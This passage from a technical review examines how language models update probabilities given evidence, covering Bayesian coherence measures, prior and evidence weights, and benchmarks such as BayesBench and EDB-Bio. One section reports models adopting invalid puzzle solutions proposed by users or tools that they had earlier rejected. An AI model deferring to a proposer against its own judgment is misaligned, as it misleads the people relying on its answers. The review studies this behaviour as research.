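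A coherent model would have a slope of 1. The models' slopes ranged from 0.30 to 0.48, so when the expected update was 2, the observed update was only about 0.6 to 1. Imran and colleagues could not explain why every model updated too little, but they found that the slope was lower when the evidence text was less probable.

Some of the shortfall may come from the order of information in the prompts rather than from incoherence. The likelihood prompt puts the author before the preference, and the posterior prompt puts the preference first. These are different texts, and probability theory doesn't require them to be equally likely. Even a perfect predictor of text could have a BCC below 1 if people who name Austen often go on to mention social observers, but people who mention social observers seldom go on to name an author.

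### Why a correlation needs a slope beside it

Imran and colleagues also tried the Bayesian Coherence Error, the average squared difference between expected and observed updates. They rejected it because a model that has learned nothing, and gives every token the same probability, gets a perfect score of 0. Its likelihoods are all equal, so its expected updates are 0, and its answers never change, so its observed updates are also 0.

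The same flaw can favour models with less extreme probabilities. Raising a model's temperature flattens its probabilities, which tends to shrink both kinds of update and the difference between them. If every log ratio halves, the squared error falls to a quarter. The BCC changed less than the error when they varied the temperature. They suggest this flaw could explain why Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr found in 2023 that GPT-4 was no more consistent with Bayes' rule than GPT-3.5, since an error measure can penalise more confident predictions.

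A correlation has a different limitation, because it does not measure the overall size of the updates. Suppose the expected updates on four items are all 0 for the uniform model and −2, −1, 1 and 2 for every other model.

| Model | Observed updates | Correlation | Slope | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent | −2, −1, 1, 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Moves a tenth as far as it should | −0.2, −0.1, 0.1, 0.2 | 1 | 0.1 | 2.03 |
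| Always moves 1 too far toward the claim | −1, 0, 2, 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right size on average, but scattered | −1, −2, 2, 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Uniform | 0, 0, 0, 0 | undefined | undefined | 0 |

The model that hardly moves has a perfect correlation, so only the slope and the error show the problem. For the model with a constant shift, the correlation and slope both look good. A study of users' claims should therefore also report the intercept, which is the observed update where the expected update is 0, because it would show a constant pull toward whatever the user says. The intercept means little for pairs of authors, since their order is arbitrary.

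A slope below 1 doesn't always mean that updates are too small. The scattered model's observed updates are as spread out as the expected ones, but its slope is still 0.8. In an ordinary least-squares fit, the slope is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the observed spread to the expected spread. If the published slopes are fits of this kind, the largest Qwen model's observed updates had about 65% of the spread of its expected ones (the slope of 0.48 divided by the correlation of 0.74). That is still too small, but the shortfall is less than the slope alone suggests. Regressions with separate terms for the prior and the evidence can give a fuller account.

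### Larger models and single conversations

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) studied larger models, such as Llama 3.1 70B, in games with hidden information. They estimated each model's beliefs by training linear classifiers on its internal activations, for example to predict an opponent's strategy from the moves so far. These estimates were usually more accurate than the model's stated beliefs, but over many rounds the updates drifted away from Bayes' rule, which a test with a single piece of evidence would miss.

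*From Prompts to Posteriors* found that the consistency of a model's stated probabilities depends heavily on whether the questions share a conversation. It tested for Dutch books, which are sets of bets that each look fair at the model's stated probabilities but together guarantee a loss. For example, someone who gives 0.6 to an event and 0.5 to its opposite should be willing to pay 1.10 for two tickets that together return exactly 1. When the questions were in separate conversations, more than half of the sets of answers allowed a Dutch book for almost every combination of model and probability rule. When they were in one conversation, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

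A model that can see its earlier answers can make the next one fit them, so passing the check in a single conversation shows that the model can do the arithmetic. Using separate prompts tests whether its credences agree when it can't reconcile them. Separate prompts are better for checking whether an ordinary reply to a user was coherent, because the user won't have asked for likelihoods first.

The same study tested longer sequences of updates with Twenty Questions. For each candidate animal, the model estimated the probability of each answer and separately judged how well the animal fitted all the answers so far. Multiplying the model's own likelihoods gave the posterior it should have reached. Without reasoning, models diverged far from this posterior after only a few questions. Reasoning greatly reduced the divergence, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

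These results use the Kullback-Leibler divergence with a lower limit of one in a million on the model's probabilities. If a model rules out an animal that should have a probability of 0.5, that animal alone adds about 6.6 to the divergence. A few animals ruled out too early can therefore dominate the average.

### How to ask for likelihoods

All these tests assume that the likelihoods accurately reflect how the model treats the evidence. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* found that they depend heavily on how the model is asked for them. When a single prompt asked for the log-likelihood ratio of some search results, the values were too large and often had the wrong sign, so that evidence for an event counted against it. Forecasts made with these values were worse in every comparison.

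The study got better results by describing one outcome at a time. The model rated how typical the search results were, from 0 to 10, in response to two separate prompts, one stating that the event would happen and the other that it would not. With the 0.5 added to each score, ratings of 8 and 2 give a log ratio of ln(8.5/2.5), or about 1.22. Separating the prompts matters because a model that sees both outcomes together may decide which is more likely and rate the evidence to match. Its prior would then affect the likelihoods, and Bayes' rule would count the prior twice.

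Typicality ratings are not probabilities, so a rating of 8 need not mean four times the probability of a rating of 2. The scale also limits every log ratio to about 3 in either direction. The ratings can show whether updates go in the right direction, but a slope calculated from them would partly reflect the choice of scale.

Asking for percentages causes a problem at the other extreme. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both now old models, about a man and a woman at a hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse. The models estimated who was the doctor, then estimated again after learning that one of the two had recently performed surgery. They also estimated what percentage of doctors and of nurses perform surgery. In at least 99% of trials, they gave exactly 0% for nurses.

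The likelihood ratio is then infinite, and Bayes' rule requires a posterior of 100% whatever the prior. All 210 of Claude's posteriors were 100% when it gave its likelihoods first, but the median was 95% when it gave them last. Vitali and Banaji regard the models' departures from Bayes' rule as tiny in practice, which is reasonable for a gap of five percentage points, but in log-odds the gap is infinite. Rounding may explain part of the gap, but the order of the questions clearly changed the answers. A study should therefore vary the order or ask the questions in separate conversations.

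### Likelihoods without stated numbers

Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, get likelihoods without asking the model for a rating or a percentage. They give the model an introduction such as "The following statement is factually true:" and calculate the probability that a particular claim comes next. They repeat this with "false" in place of "true". Their measure, Contrastive Factual Evidence, is

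log P(claim | "true" introduction) − log P(claim | "false" introduction).

Subtraction removes errors that affect both terms equally. A claim with a rare place name is improbable after either introduction, but that says nothing about whether it is true. Srey and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting calibration error. If the errors in the two log-likelihoods have the same average, the same standard deviation σ and a correlation of ρ, and the prior is right, the calibration error is at most

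[σ / (2√2)] × √(1 − ρ).

When σ is 1, the bound is 0.35 for unrelated errors and 0.11 for errors with a correlation of 0.9. The proof doesn't establish how correlated the errors are in real models, but the experiments suggest that subtraction helps. They covered 48,680 true and false statements in eight languages, with models of up to 14 billion parameters. Each log-likelihood alone ranked a true statement above a false one in 60 to 63% of pairs, and their difference did so in 69%.

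When its log ratios were converted to probabilities, the method had the lowest average calibration error of the ten methods compared, at 0.115. But its average Brier score was 0.2405, hardly better than the 0.25 of a model that always answers 0.5. One reason is that the method divides the log ratio by the number of tokens in the claim. With a prior of 0.5, a ten-token claim with a log ratio of 2 should have a probability of 0.88, but the division reduces the log ratio to 0.2 and the probability to 0.55. Leaving out the division made almost no difference to the ranking of claims.

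The conversion also needs a prior. Srey and colleagues assumed that half the claims were true. When they made the mix of true and false claims very uneven, the calibration error rose from about 0.1 to 0.4. Supplying the correct prior lowered the error to as little as 0.04, without any change to the evidence scores.

A similar contrast could measure how strong a user's remark is as evidence, according to the model's own likelihoods. The researcher would calculate the model's probability for the same remark after a text in which the bridge opened in 1880 and after one in which it opened in 1930. These texts should not repeat the remark's wording, and the results would depend on the years chosen.

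### Testing only the direction

A less demanding test needs no likelihoods. The researcher decides which way the evidence points and checks whether the model's confidence moves that way. Kim and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, using explanations that supported the right answer, altered versions that conflicted with it, and supporting explanations with some conflicting sentences added. They averaged the confidence levels that the models stated.

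| Model and questions | No evidence | Supporting | Conflicting | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, science | 0.851 | 0.943 | 0.827 | 0.945 |
| GPT-4o, science | 0.925 | 0.986 | 0.875 | 0.977 |
| GPT-3.5, mathematics | 0.740 | 0.998 | 0.931 | 0.949 |
| GPT-4o, mathematics | 0.924 | 0.991 | 0.883 | 0.957 |

Supporting evidence raised confidence for both models on every set of questions. Conflicting evidence lowered it less reliably, and significantly only for GPT-4o's stated confidence. On mathematics, GPT-3.5 became much more confident after reading a conflicting explanation, while its accuracy fell from 7.8% to 2.3%. Irrelevant text should not have changed confidence, but it usually lowered it, as in the GPT-4o result described earlier. Kim and colleagues conclude that the models follow Bayesian principles for confirming evidence but not for disconfirming or irrelevant evidence.

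The conclusion about disconfirming evidence is too strong, because these averages can also mix confidence in different answers. If a conflicting explanation makes GPT-3.5 change its answer, it can be more confident in the new answer than it was in the old one without violating Bayes' rule. A proper test would track the model's credence in one fixed answer. The problem is less serious for supporting evidence on science questions, where accuracy was already fairly high without the evidence.

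They also varied how reliable the evidence was, for example by attributing it to an authoritative source or an anonymous post. More reliable evidence produced significantly higher confidence when they measured confidence by stated numbers or repeated sampling, but not when they measured it by token probabilities.

### When a less coherent update is more accurate

Making a model coherent can make its forecasts worse. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) compared several ways for a model to take in evidence. Some produced nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often performed better on tasks than exact Bayesian calculation. The researchers take this as a sign that the models' probabilistic assumptions about the world are wrong.

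*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* found a similar result on 80 forecasting questions. Its normal method, which lets the model revise its probability directly as it reads, had a Brier score of about 0.088. Applying Bayes' rule to the typicality ratings gave about 0.117 at best, compared with 0.136 for the prior alone. The Bayes' rule calculation did worse than the normal method even though it had the advantage of log ratios multiplied by whatever factor worked best on the same questions.

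That factor was 0.35 for the best version, so the ratings worked best at about a third of their full strength. One likely reason is that search results often repeat one another, so adding up their log ratios counts the same information several times. In a version that showed the model the full history of searches and results, the best factor was 0, which means ignoring the ratings.

If a model's posterior doesn't match its own likelihoods, at least one of its answers is wrong, but the mismatch doesn't show which. If the likelihoods are wrong, as they seem to be in these forecasts, changing the posterior to match them would make it worse.

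## How much weight models give to prior belief and to evidence

Under Bayes' rule, the same evidence changes the log-odds by the same amount whatever the prior. If models follow this rule, their log-odds changes can be compared fairly even when their priors differ. But a language model may respond differently to the same evidence depending on how confident it was beforehand, and its log-odds change then depends on the prior, as every other measure does.

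### Separate weights for the prior and the evidence

Psychologists and economists test for this with a regression:

posterior log-odds = c × prior log-odds + b × log-likelihood ratio + bias.

Under Bayes' rule, c and b are both 1 and the bias is 0. A c below 1 means the prior has too little influence on the posterior, which psychologists call base-rate neglect. A b below 1 means the evidence has too little influence, which they call conservatism. The bias is a constant shift toward or away from the claim, whatever the prior and the evidence.

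Subtracting the prior log-odds from both sides gives the update:

log-odds change = (c − 1) × prior log-odds + b × log-likelihood ratio + bias.

The prior drops out only if c is 1. The table shows the posterior, with the change in log-odds in brackets, when the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 4 and there is no bias.

| Prior | Bayes' rule | Base-rate neglect (c = 0.5, b = 1) | Conservatism (c = 1, b = 0.5) |
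|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.308 (1.39) | 0.571 (2.49) | 0.182 (0.69) |
| 0.50 | 0.800 (1.39) | 0.800 (1.39) | 0.667 (0.69) |
| 0.90 | 0.973 (1.39) | 0.923 (0.29) | 0.947 (0.69) |
| 0.98 | 0.995 (1.39) | 0.966 (−0.56) | 0.990 (0.69) |

Conservatism halves every log-odds change, so changes from different priors can still be compared fairly. Base-rate neglect halves the prior log-odds instead. A researcher who looked only at log-odds changes would therefore call the same model gullible at a prior of 0.10 and stubborn at 0.90, when its only error is underweighting the prior. At a prior of 0.98, evidence *for* the claim even lowers the model's credence. This happens at any prior above 16/17, or about 0.94, where halving the prior log-odds subtracts more than the evidence adds.

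Such a model would also change its credence after reading text with no evidential value (a likelihood ratio of 1), from 0.90 to 0.75 or from 0.10 to 0.25. A control with irrelevant text can therefore reveal base-rate neglect, provided the claims have a range of priors. If half the claims start at 0.90 and half at 0.10, however, the rises and falls cancel and the average change is 0.

Researchers cannot tell from a single update which weight is wrong. A rise from 0.90 to 0.923 fits a prior weight (c) of 0.5 and an evidence weight (b) of 1 as well as it fits a c of 1 and a b of 0.21. To estimate c, researchers need to test the same evidence at several priors. To estimate b, they also need likelihood ratios, which Imran and colleagues took from the model for their coherence slope. Other options are to fit a slope to how the claims turned out, or to construct problems in which the likelihood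 ratios are known.

### Conservatism and base-rate neglect in people

The psychologist Ward Edwards studied conservatism with bags of poker chips. Suppose one bag has 70% red chips and another has 30%. Someone picks a bag at random, draws twelve chips, replacing each one, and gets eight red and four blue. Most people say the probability that this is the mostly red bag is 70 or 80%, but the correct answer is 97%. The prior is 0.50, so its log-odds are 0 and the weight on the prior, c, has no effect. The log-likelihood ratio is 4 × ln(7/3), or 3.39. An answer of 75% has log-odds of 1.10, so the weight on the evidence, b, is 1.10/3.39, or about 0.32.

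Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky later drew attention to base-rate neglect. This is compatible with Edwards's finding that people moved too little from their priors, because c and b can both be below 1. The economist David Grether introduced the regression in 1980, in an experiment that varied both the priors and the evidence. In later economics experiments where people updated step by step, the average weights were about 0.88 for the prior and 0.53 for the evidence.

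One weight can also be too low while the other is too high. In the experiment reported in *Fooling Yourself* (2026), people's c was below 1, but they overreacted to informative clues, so their b was too high.

The weight people give to evidence can change with its strength. Kahneman and Tversky asked people which of two decks a sample of cards came from, one with two thirds of its cards marked "X" and the other with one third. When the sample had four X's and two other cards, the median probability people gave for the first deck was 68%. With forty X's and twenty others it was 70%, although the correct probability had risen from 80% to 99.9999%. The implied weight on evidence, b, falls from 0.54 to 0.06. A weight fitted to weak evidence may therefore be badly wrong for strong evidence, and this could be true of language models too.

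### Other reasons for a low weight

Random error in the measured prior lowers the estimate of c. Suppose a model follows Bayes' rule exactly, its true prior log-odds have a standard deviation of 1 across claims, and each reading has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The regression gives a c of about 0.8 instead of 1, because 20% of the variation in the measured priors is noise. Researchers can correct for this by taking two separate readings of each prior and using one to predict the other.

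A model can also be conservative in a way that doesn't fit the regression. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen et al., 2026) describes a rule in which the posterior is a weighted average of the prior and the correct posterior. If a model always moves halfway to the correct probability, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises its log-odds by 0.83 from a prior of 0.10, 0.62 from 0.50 and 0.49 from 0.90. A regression on these three updates gives a c of about 0.92, which looks like mild base-rate neglect even though the model's only error is moving too little.

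Cheng and colleagues also prompted models to follow a stated updating rule while judging criminal trials from London's Old Bailey. One of these rules was the regression with chosen weights. Large models could approximate the rules, but small ones failed. Fitted weights therefore describe a model under a particular prompt and might change under another.

The scale of a model's logits affects b but not c, because it multiplies the prior and posterior log-odds by the same factor. This makes c easier than b to compare between models when probabilities are read from tokens.

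*Two base rates, two weights* (2026) considers people who neglect both how common the outcome is and how common the evidence is. A regression on log-odds can't detect the second kind of neglect, because the overall probability of the evidence cancels in the odds, but that neglect could still distort a judgment about the claim alone.

### The weight on the prior in twelve models

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) provides the most extensive estimates of c for language models, based on more than ten million trials on twelve open models from the Llama, Qwen3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3 families. In one example, the problem is 4 × 28 + 15, and a calculator returns 137 instead of the correct answer, 127.

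They measured the log-probability of each candidate answer when the model saw only the problem, then again after a user or a tool had proposed an answer. Write v for the proposed answer, y for some other answer, q for probabilities before the proposal and p for those after it. Their law is

log [p(v)/p(y)] = c × log [q(v)/q(y)] + tilt.

The tilt is everything the message adds in favour of v, such as the apparent reliability of its source. It combines the evidence term and the bias, so the experiment can estimate c but not b. Suppose a model's initial probability for 127 is twenty times its probability for 137. With a c of 0.4, this ratio shrinks to about 3.3 before the tilt is added.

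In the nine models tested on arithmetic, c was between 0.20 and 0.65, with standard errors below 0.02. The value of c depended on where the proposal seemed to come from.

| Model | c when a user proposes the answer | c when a tool proposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.85 | 0.44 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.61 | 0.42 |
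| Qwen3-4B | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.44 | 0.33 |

All nine models gave their prior less weight when the answer came from a tool, and Gemma-4-E4B gave it none. The weight also varied between subjects, ranging from 0.13 to 0.69 across 51 combinations of model and subject. For Llama-3.3-70B, it was 0.64 in arithmetic and 0.17 in logic puzzles. A researcher therefore can't measure a model's c once and use it to correct log-odds changes for every subject and source of answers.

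A model's prior can strongly affect which answers it accepts, even when the model discounts that prior. When someone else proposed Gemma-4-31B's own most common wrong answer, the model accepted it 65% of the time, compared with only 6% for other comparable wrong answers.

As the law predicts, the relation between prior and posterior log-odds was close to a straight line. But the law also assumes that a message changes only the proposed answer's relative probability, and the messages often made nearby answers more probable too. The proposed answer received only 31 to 60% of the total tilt. Kawada and Kellis therefore treat the law as an approximation when applying it to the whole range of answers.

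A c below 1 in this experiment isn't necessarily irrational, because the estimate comes from comparing different proposed answers to the same problem. For a Bayesian reader, the log-likelihood ratio of a proposal is

log [r/(1 − r)] − log ν(v),

where r is the probability that the source is right and ν(v) is the probability that it gives v when it is wrong. For a calculator that is right 99% of the time and whose errors are spread evenly over 1,000 numbers, this is about 11.5. But if a source tends to make the same mistakes as the model, the wrong answers that the model finds plausible are also common mistakes for the source, so they are weaker evidence. Even a Bayesian reader would then have a measured c below 1.

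This explanation doesn't fit the difference between users and tools. A person doing sums is presumably more likely than a faulty calculator to make the same mistakes as a language model, so c should be lower for users, but it was higher in all nine models. The models probably do really neglect the prior to some extent.

A related experiment casts doubt on whether models use their own judgment of a proposed solution at all. Twelve models were given logic puzzles with proposed solutions that broke the rules. When asked to solve the puzzles, each model adopted at least 93% of the solutions it had rejected in a separate prompt. Qwen3-32B adopted every invalid solution, even though it had rejected them all. Longer reasoning can help. On some science problems, Gemma-4-31B adopted 93% of wrong proposals when it answered briefly, 45% when it wrote out short workings, and 21% when it wrote long ones.

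### Evidence that fades over a conversation

If c is below 1 at every turn, the influence of early evidence shrinks each time new evidence arrives. Suppose a model with c = 0.5 and b = 1 starts at a credence of 0.50 and receives a series of independent items of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 4. Its credence rises to 0.80, 0.889 and 0.919, while Bayes' rule gives 0.80, 0.941 and 0.985. The model never passes 0.941, however many items follow, because at that level the discount removes as much log-odds as each new item adds.

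Kawada and Kellis tested this with pairs of messages on arithmetic problems. The combined shift in log-odds fell short of the sum of the two separate shifts by 39 to 71% of the first message's shift. Their law, fitted to single messages, had predicted a shortfall of 47 to 91%, so its direction was right and its size roughly right. Later messages also had more influence than earlier ones. Repeating the same message had little further effect on most models. The law doesn't predict this, but the result is sensible because a repeated message adds little or no evidence.

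*Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters* (2025) also found that models give past evidence less than full weight. This is reasonable when the quantity might have changed since, like a river's level, but not when it is fixed, like the year a bridge opened. If a study adds up a model's log-odds changes over a conversation, the total therefore depends on the order of the arguments as well as their strength.

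### Tests with a known posterior

Researchers who generate the evidence themselves know the correct posterior, so they can judge the whole update. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) did this for two of its four tasks. It tested seven open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, from the older Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families.

In one task, a model saw 100 flips of a coin whose bias it did not know. If every bias is equally probable at the outset, the correct probability of heads on the next flip is

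(1 + heads so far) / (2 + flips so far).

If a coin lands heads 15 times in 20 flips, the correct probability of heads on the next flip is 16/22, or 0.73. The researchers asked each model to predict the next flip, read its token probabilities for the two answers, and averaged them over both ways of assigning letters to the answers. They measured error as the absolute difference between this average and the correct probability. Smaller models often stayed too close to 0.5, while larger ones often moved too far toward 0 or 1.

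The larger models may not have been as overconfident as this suggests, because the prompt required a one-letter prediction. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the best prediction is heads on every flip, so a model that gives heads a token probability of almost 1 may only be choosing the more probable answer. Asking for a percentage would help distinguish this from overreaction to the evidence.

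The errors also depended on how the flips were divided into messages. For Qwen 2.5 3B, the average error was 26.4 percentage points with one flip per message, 15.3 with ten per message and 18.2 with all 100 together. The evidence was equivalent in each case, so a weight fitted to the one-flip conversations would partly reflect the message format.

The other task with a known posterior used film ratings. The model read descriptions of four types of viewer, then saw 50 ratings from a new viewer, with the film titles replaced by labels. It had to identify the new viewer's type and predict their rating of another film. The table gives the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) between the model's distribution and the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 100.

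| Model | Error on viewer type | Error on predicted rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 61.4 | 28.1 |
| Qwen 3B | 61.3 | 36.7 |
| Qwen 7B | 55.8 | 49.8 |
| Llama 8B | 61.9 | 39.7 |
| Qwen 14B | 51.4 | 56.5 |
| Qwen 32B | 47.3 | 65.7 |
| Llama 70B | 45.4 | 53.0 |

Larger models were generally better at identifying the type but worse at giving a distribution over ratings. Samanta and colleagues conclude that models can infer hidden facts without using them reliably in later predictions. But the rating question, like the coin question, asked for a single letter, which may have rewarded a best guess. The correct posterior also used the full distribution of each type's ratings, while the models saw only averages, so even perfect reasoning from the prompt would have produced some error.

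These distances measure how far a model is from the correct posterior but don't explain why. A model that neglects its prior and one that underrates new evidence can have the same error. Researchers could estimate c and b separately by regressing the log-odds between two viewer types after each rating on the log-odds before it and the new rating's log-likelihood ratio, since the likelihood ratio of every rating is known. The conversations also included the model's previous guesses about the type, which it may have treated as evidence, so the regression should be repeated on conversations without them.

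The remaining two tasks, judging who was at fault in personal disputes and how urgent a patient's symptoms were, have no formula for the correct posterior, so Samanta and colleagues compared the models' answers with Reddit verdicts and with urgency labels from a dataset. Models gave a lower probability that the person describing a dispute was at fault when they discussed it with that person than when they only read the same facts. The larger models mostly corrected this as more evidence arrived. In the medical task, all seven models often rated urgent cases as emergencies. Even when the simulated patient described the symptoms accurately, they did so in 54 to 95% of urgent cases.

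Newer models can do much better when the problem is stated in numbers. *From Prompts to Posteriors* tested models on invented classes of protein, with randomly generated probabilities that they could not have learned in training. Recent reasoning models calculated the posterior exactly when a formula existed. When none existed, they came close if they could run code. These models can evidently weigh the prior and the evidence correctly when given numbers for both. A user's remark about a bridge comes without a likelihood ratio, so even a model that applies Bayes' rule perfectly has to estimate how strong the remark is as evidence.

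## Testing updates when the likelihoods are unknown

Most evidence a model receives has no known likelihood ratio, and the model's own estimate of the ratio may be wrong. Researchers can still test whether its updates are the right size. If they can find out which claims were true, they can check whether larger updates went with a correspondingly higher chance of truth. If they can't, they can look for patterns in the credences themselves, because a Bayesian's probabilities don't change in a predictable direction.

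### Comparing updates with outcomes

Igoe and colleagues built EDB-Bio from 96,000 biological hypotheses that published studies have tested directly. The hypotheses concern the effects of drugs on gene activity in cancer cells, the genes that cancer cells need to survive, and the links between genetic variants and human traits. A typical hypothesis is that a certain drug increases the activity of a certain gene in a certain line of cancer cells. The model receives up to 16 related results, such as the effect of the same drug on other cells, but not the result of the direct test. It then outputs a probability that the hypothesis is true. Half the hypotheses in each field are true.

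The test used 256 hypotheses from each field. The model gave a probability for each hypothesis before any evidence and again after each new result. Every change in log-odds was measured in decibans, so a rise in probability from 0.50 to 0.80 counts as about 6 decibans.

An update of 6 decibans quadruples the model's odds, so the actual odds of truth should also be four times higher. Suppose half of the hypotheses that start at a probability of 0.50 and hardly move are true. Then 80% of those that start at 0.50 and rise by 6 decibans should be true. If only 60% are true, the actual odds are 1.5, a gain of 1.8 decibans, and the updates are more than three times too large.

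The published calculation sorts the updates into five groups by size and five bands by starting credence. Within each band, it compares the odds of truth in each size group with the odds in the group whose updates are closest to zero, then pools the results across bands. The slope β is the change in the actual odds per deciban of stated update. It is 1 if updates are the right size on average and below 1 if they are too large. If β is 0.5, halving every update would correct them on average. Noé and colleagues set out this standard for classifiers, and the calculation applies it to a model's updates.

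Holding the starting credence fixed matters because that credence also predicts whether the hypothesis is true. Suppose a model's probabilities are accurate, but most of its rises start from 0.10 and most of its near-zero updates start from 0.90. A rise of 6 decibans from 0.10 brings the credence to 0.31, so about 31% of the hypotheses with that rise are true, compared with about 90% of those that stayed near 0.90. Without bands of starting credence, a rise in the model's credence would look like evidence against the hypothesis.

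The bands also separate the weight on the prior from the weight on the evidence in the regression of the posterior on both. If a model neglects its prior, all its updates from the same starting credence shift by the same amount, which has little effect on the slope. β is therefore roughly 1/b, where b is the weight on the evidence, and a model that neglects its prior could still have a β of 1.

### Moving toward the truth and forecasting well

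Every model that Igoe and colleagues tested had a β below 1, meaning it overreacted to evidence. The open model Qwen3-30B-A3B, answering without reasoning, had a β of 0.13, so its updates were about eight times too large. The researchers also trained three versions of this model, all named Ibis0, to give accurate probabilities. The version that outputs a number through a classifier had the best Brier score of any model, 0.177, but its β was 0.41. The version that writes a probability without reasoning had a slightly worse Brier score, 0.193, but its β was 0.89, and it was the only model whose 95% interval for β included 1. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol had βs between 0.13 and 0.89.

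Random variation in the stated probabilities explains some of this. Each probability except the classifier's was a single sample, and sampling noise adds to the size of updates without making them more informative. If noise accounts for half the variance of a model's measured updates, a true β of 1 will appear as about 0.5. The classifier always gives the same number for the same prompt, so sampling noise can't explain its 0.41.

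The 0.89 excludes updates of exactly zero, which made up 1% of the classifier's updates but 68% of those from the version with the best β. When that version changed its probability, it did so by about the right amount, but β doesn't measure whether it should also have changed it in the other cases.

A model can overreact to single results and still forecast well. If the classifier's starting credence is accurate, a β of 0.41 means the best forecast lies about 41% of the way from its old log-odds to its new ones. Each update therefore loses some of the useful information in the previous probability. But the classifier was the best at ranking true hypotheses above false ones, which improves a Brier score considerably.

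Ranking the models by how far they moved toward the right answer gives a third ordering. After all 16 results, untrained Qwen3 had moved furthest, by an average of 4.37 decibans. The classifier had moved 3.65, and Claude Opus 5 had moved least, at 1.39. Yet untrained Qwen3 had the worst Brier score, 0.334, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always answering 0.5.

A model that overreacts to evidence can move further toward the truth on average than a Bayesian and still have a worse Brier score. Suppose a test is right 80% of the time and a claim starts at 0.50. A Bayesian moves 6 decibans toward the truth in 80% of cases and 6 away from it in the rest, for an average of 3.6 toward the truth and a Brier score of 0.16. A model that doubles every update moves 7.2 decibans toward the truth on average, but its Brier score worsens to 0.18 because it is more confident when it is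 wrong. A study that reported only movement toward the truth would rank this model above the Bayesian.

The frontier models' probabilities were too low overall, an error that β does not measure. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol gave the true hypothesis the higher probability in about 75% and 74% of pairs, but their Brier scores were 0.277 and 0.288, worse than always answering 0.5. β depends only on differences between updates from similar starting points, so it would be the same if all the starting points were too low.

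Igoe and colleagues also compared the size of updates with biologists' ranking of how relevant each kind of result is. The version with the best β correlated most strongly with the ranking, at 0.18 to 0.37 across the three fields, compared with 0.09 to 0.19 for the classifier. These correlations are weak, and the ranking may be partly wrong. All the models gave more weight than the biologists did to results about the same genetic variant but a different trait.

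### Order and conflicting evidence

Two further tests on EDB-Bio don't depend on outcomes. The order test gives the model one highly relevant result and nine neutral ones. The relevant result appears first, fourth, seventh or tenth, and nothing else changes. Since the evidence is the same, the model's probability should be too. The order effect is the log-odds when the relevant result comes first, minus the average log-odds for the other three positions.

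The composition test uses a strong result in favour of a hypothesis and an altered copy with the effect reversed. The model sees each result alone, then both together in each order. If the results are conditionally independent, their separate log-odds changes should add up to the joint change. For example, if the favourable result adds 6 decibans and the unfavourable one subtracts 5, the pair should add 1. If the pair adds 4, the departure from additivity is 3 decibans.

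| Model | Brier score | Order effect (decibans) | Departure from additivity (decibans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, no reasoning | 0.334 | +0.69 | 7.54 |
| Qwen3, reasoning | 0.297 | +0.20 | 2.87 |
| Ibis0, classifier | 0.177 | +1.01 | 4.16 |
| Ibis0, no reasoning | 0.193 | +0.18 | 0.94 |
| Ibis0, reasoning | 0.207 | −0.27 | 0.98 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.288 | −0.03 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | −0.27 | 1.55 |

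The classifier had the best Brier score but also the largest order effect. The effect is modest, since 1 deciban moves a credence from 0.50 to about 0.56. GPT-5.6-sol was the most consistent model on both tests, although its forecasts were poor. Reasoning shifted the order effect by about half a deciban in both versions of the open model. This shift removed most of the preference for early evidence in Qwen3 and produced a slight preference for late evidence in Ibis0.

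The departures from additivity are larger. Untrained Qwen3 departs by 7.54 decibans, a factor of almost 6 in the odds. A small departure isn't necessarily a mistake, because a reader who sees two similar measurements with opposite results may reasonably suspect that one is faulty, in which case the results are not conditionally independent. Such suspicion seems unlikely to explain 7.54 decibans, since the same model departs by 2.87 with reasoning.

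### Why changes in probability should average zero

A Bayesian cannot expect evidence to raise its credence. If it did, it should already have raised it. To derive this, take the two possible posteriors and weight each by the probability of the evidence that leads to it:

P(E) × P(H|E) + P(not-E) × P(H|not-E) = P(H and E) + P(H and not-E) = P(H).

The expected posterior therefore equals the prior, and the expected value of d is 0. The same derivation works for any number of possible results. A quantity whose expected next value equals its current value is a *martingale*.

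Suppose a claim has a prior of 0.20 and a test is 80% accurate whether the claim is true or false. The probability of a positive result is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.32. A positive result raises the credence to 0.16/0.32 = 0.50, and a negative one lowers it to 0.04/0.68 = 0.059. The average is

0.32 × 0.50 + 0.68 × 0.059 = 0.20.

The log-odds change is 1.39 after a positive result and −1.39 after a negative one. A negative result is more than twice as probable, so the expected change is

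0.32 × 1.39 − 0.68 × 1.39 = −0.50.

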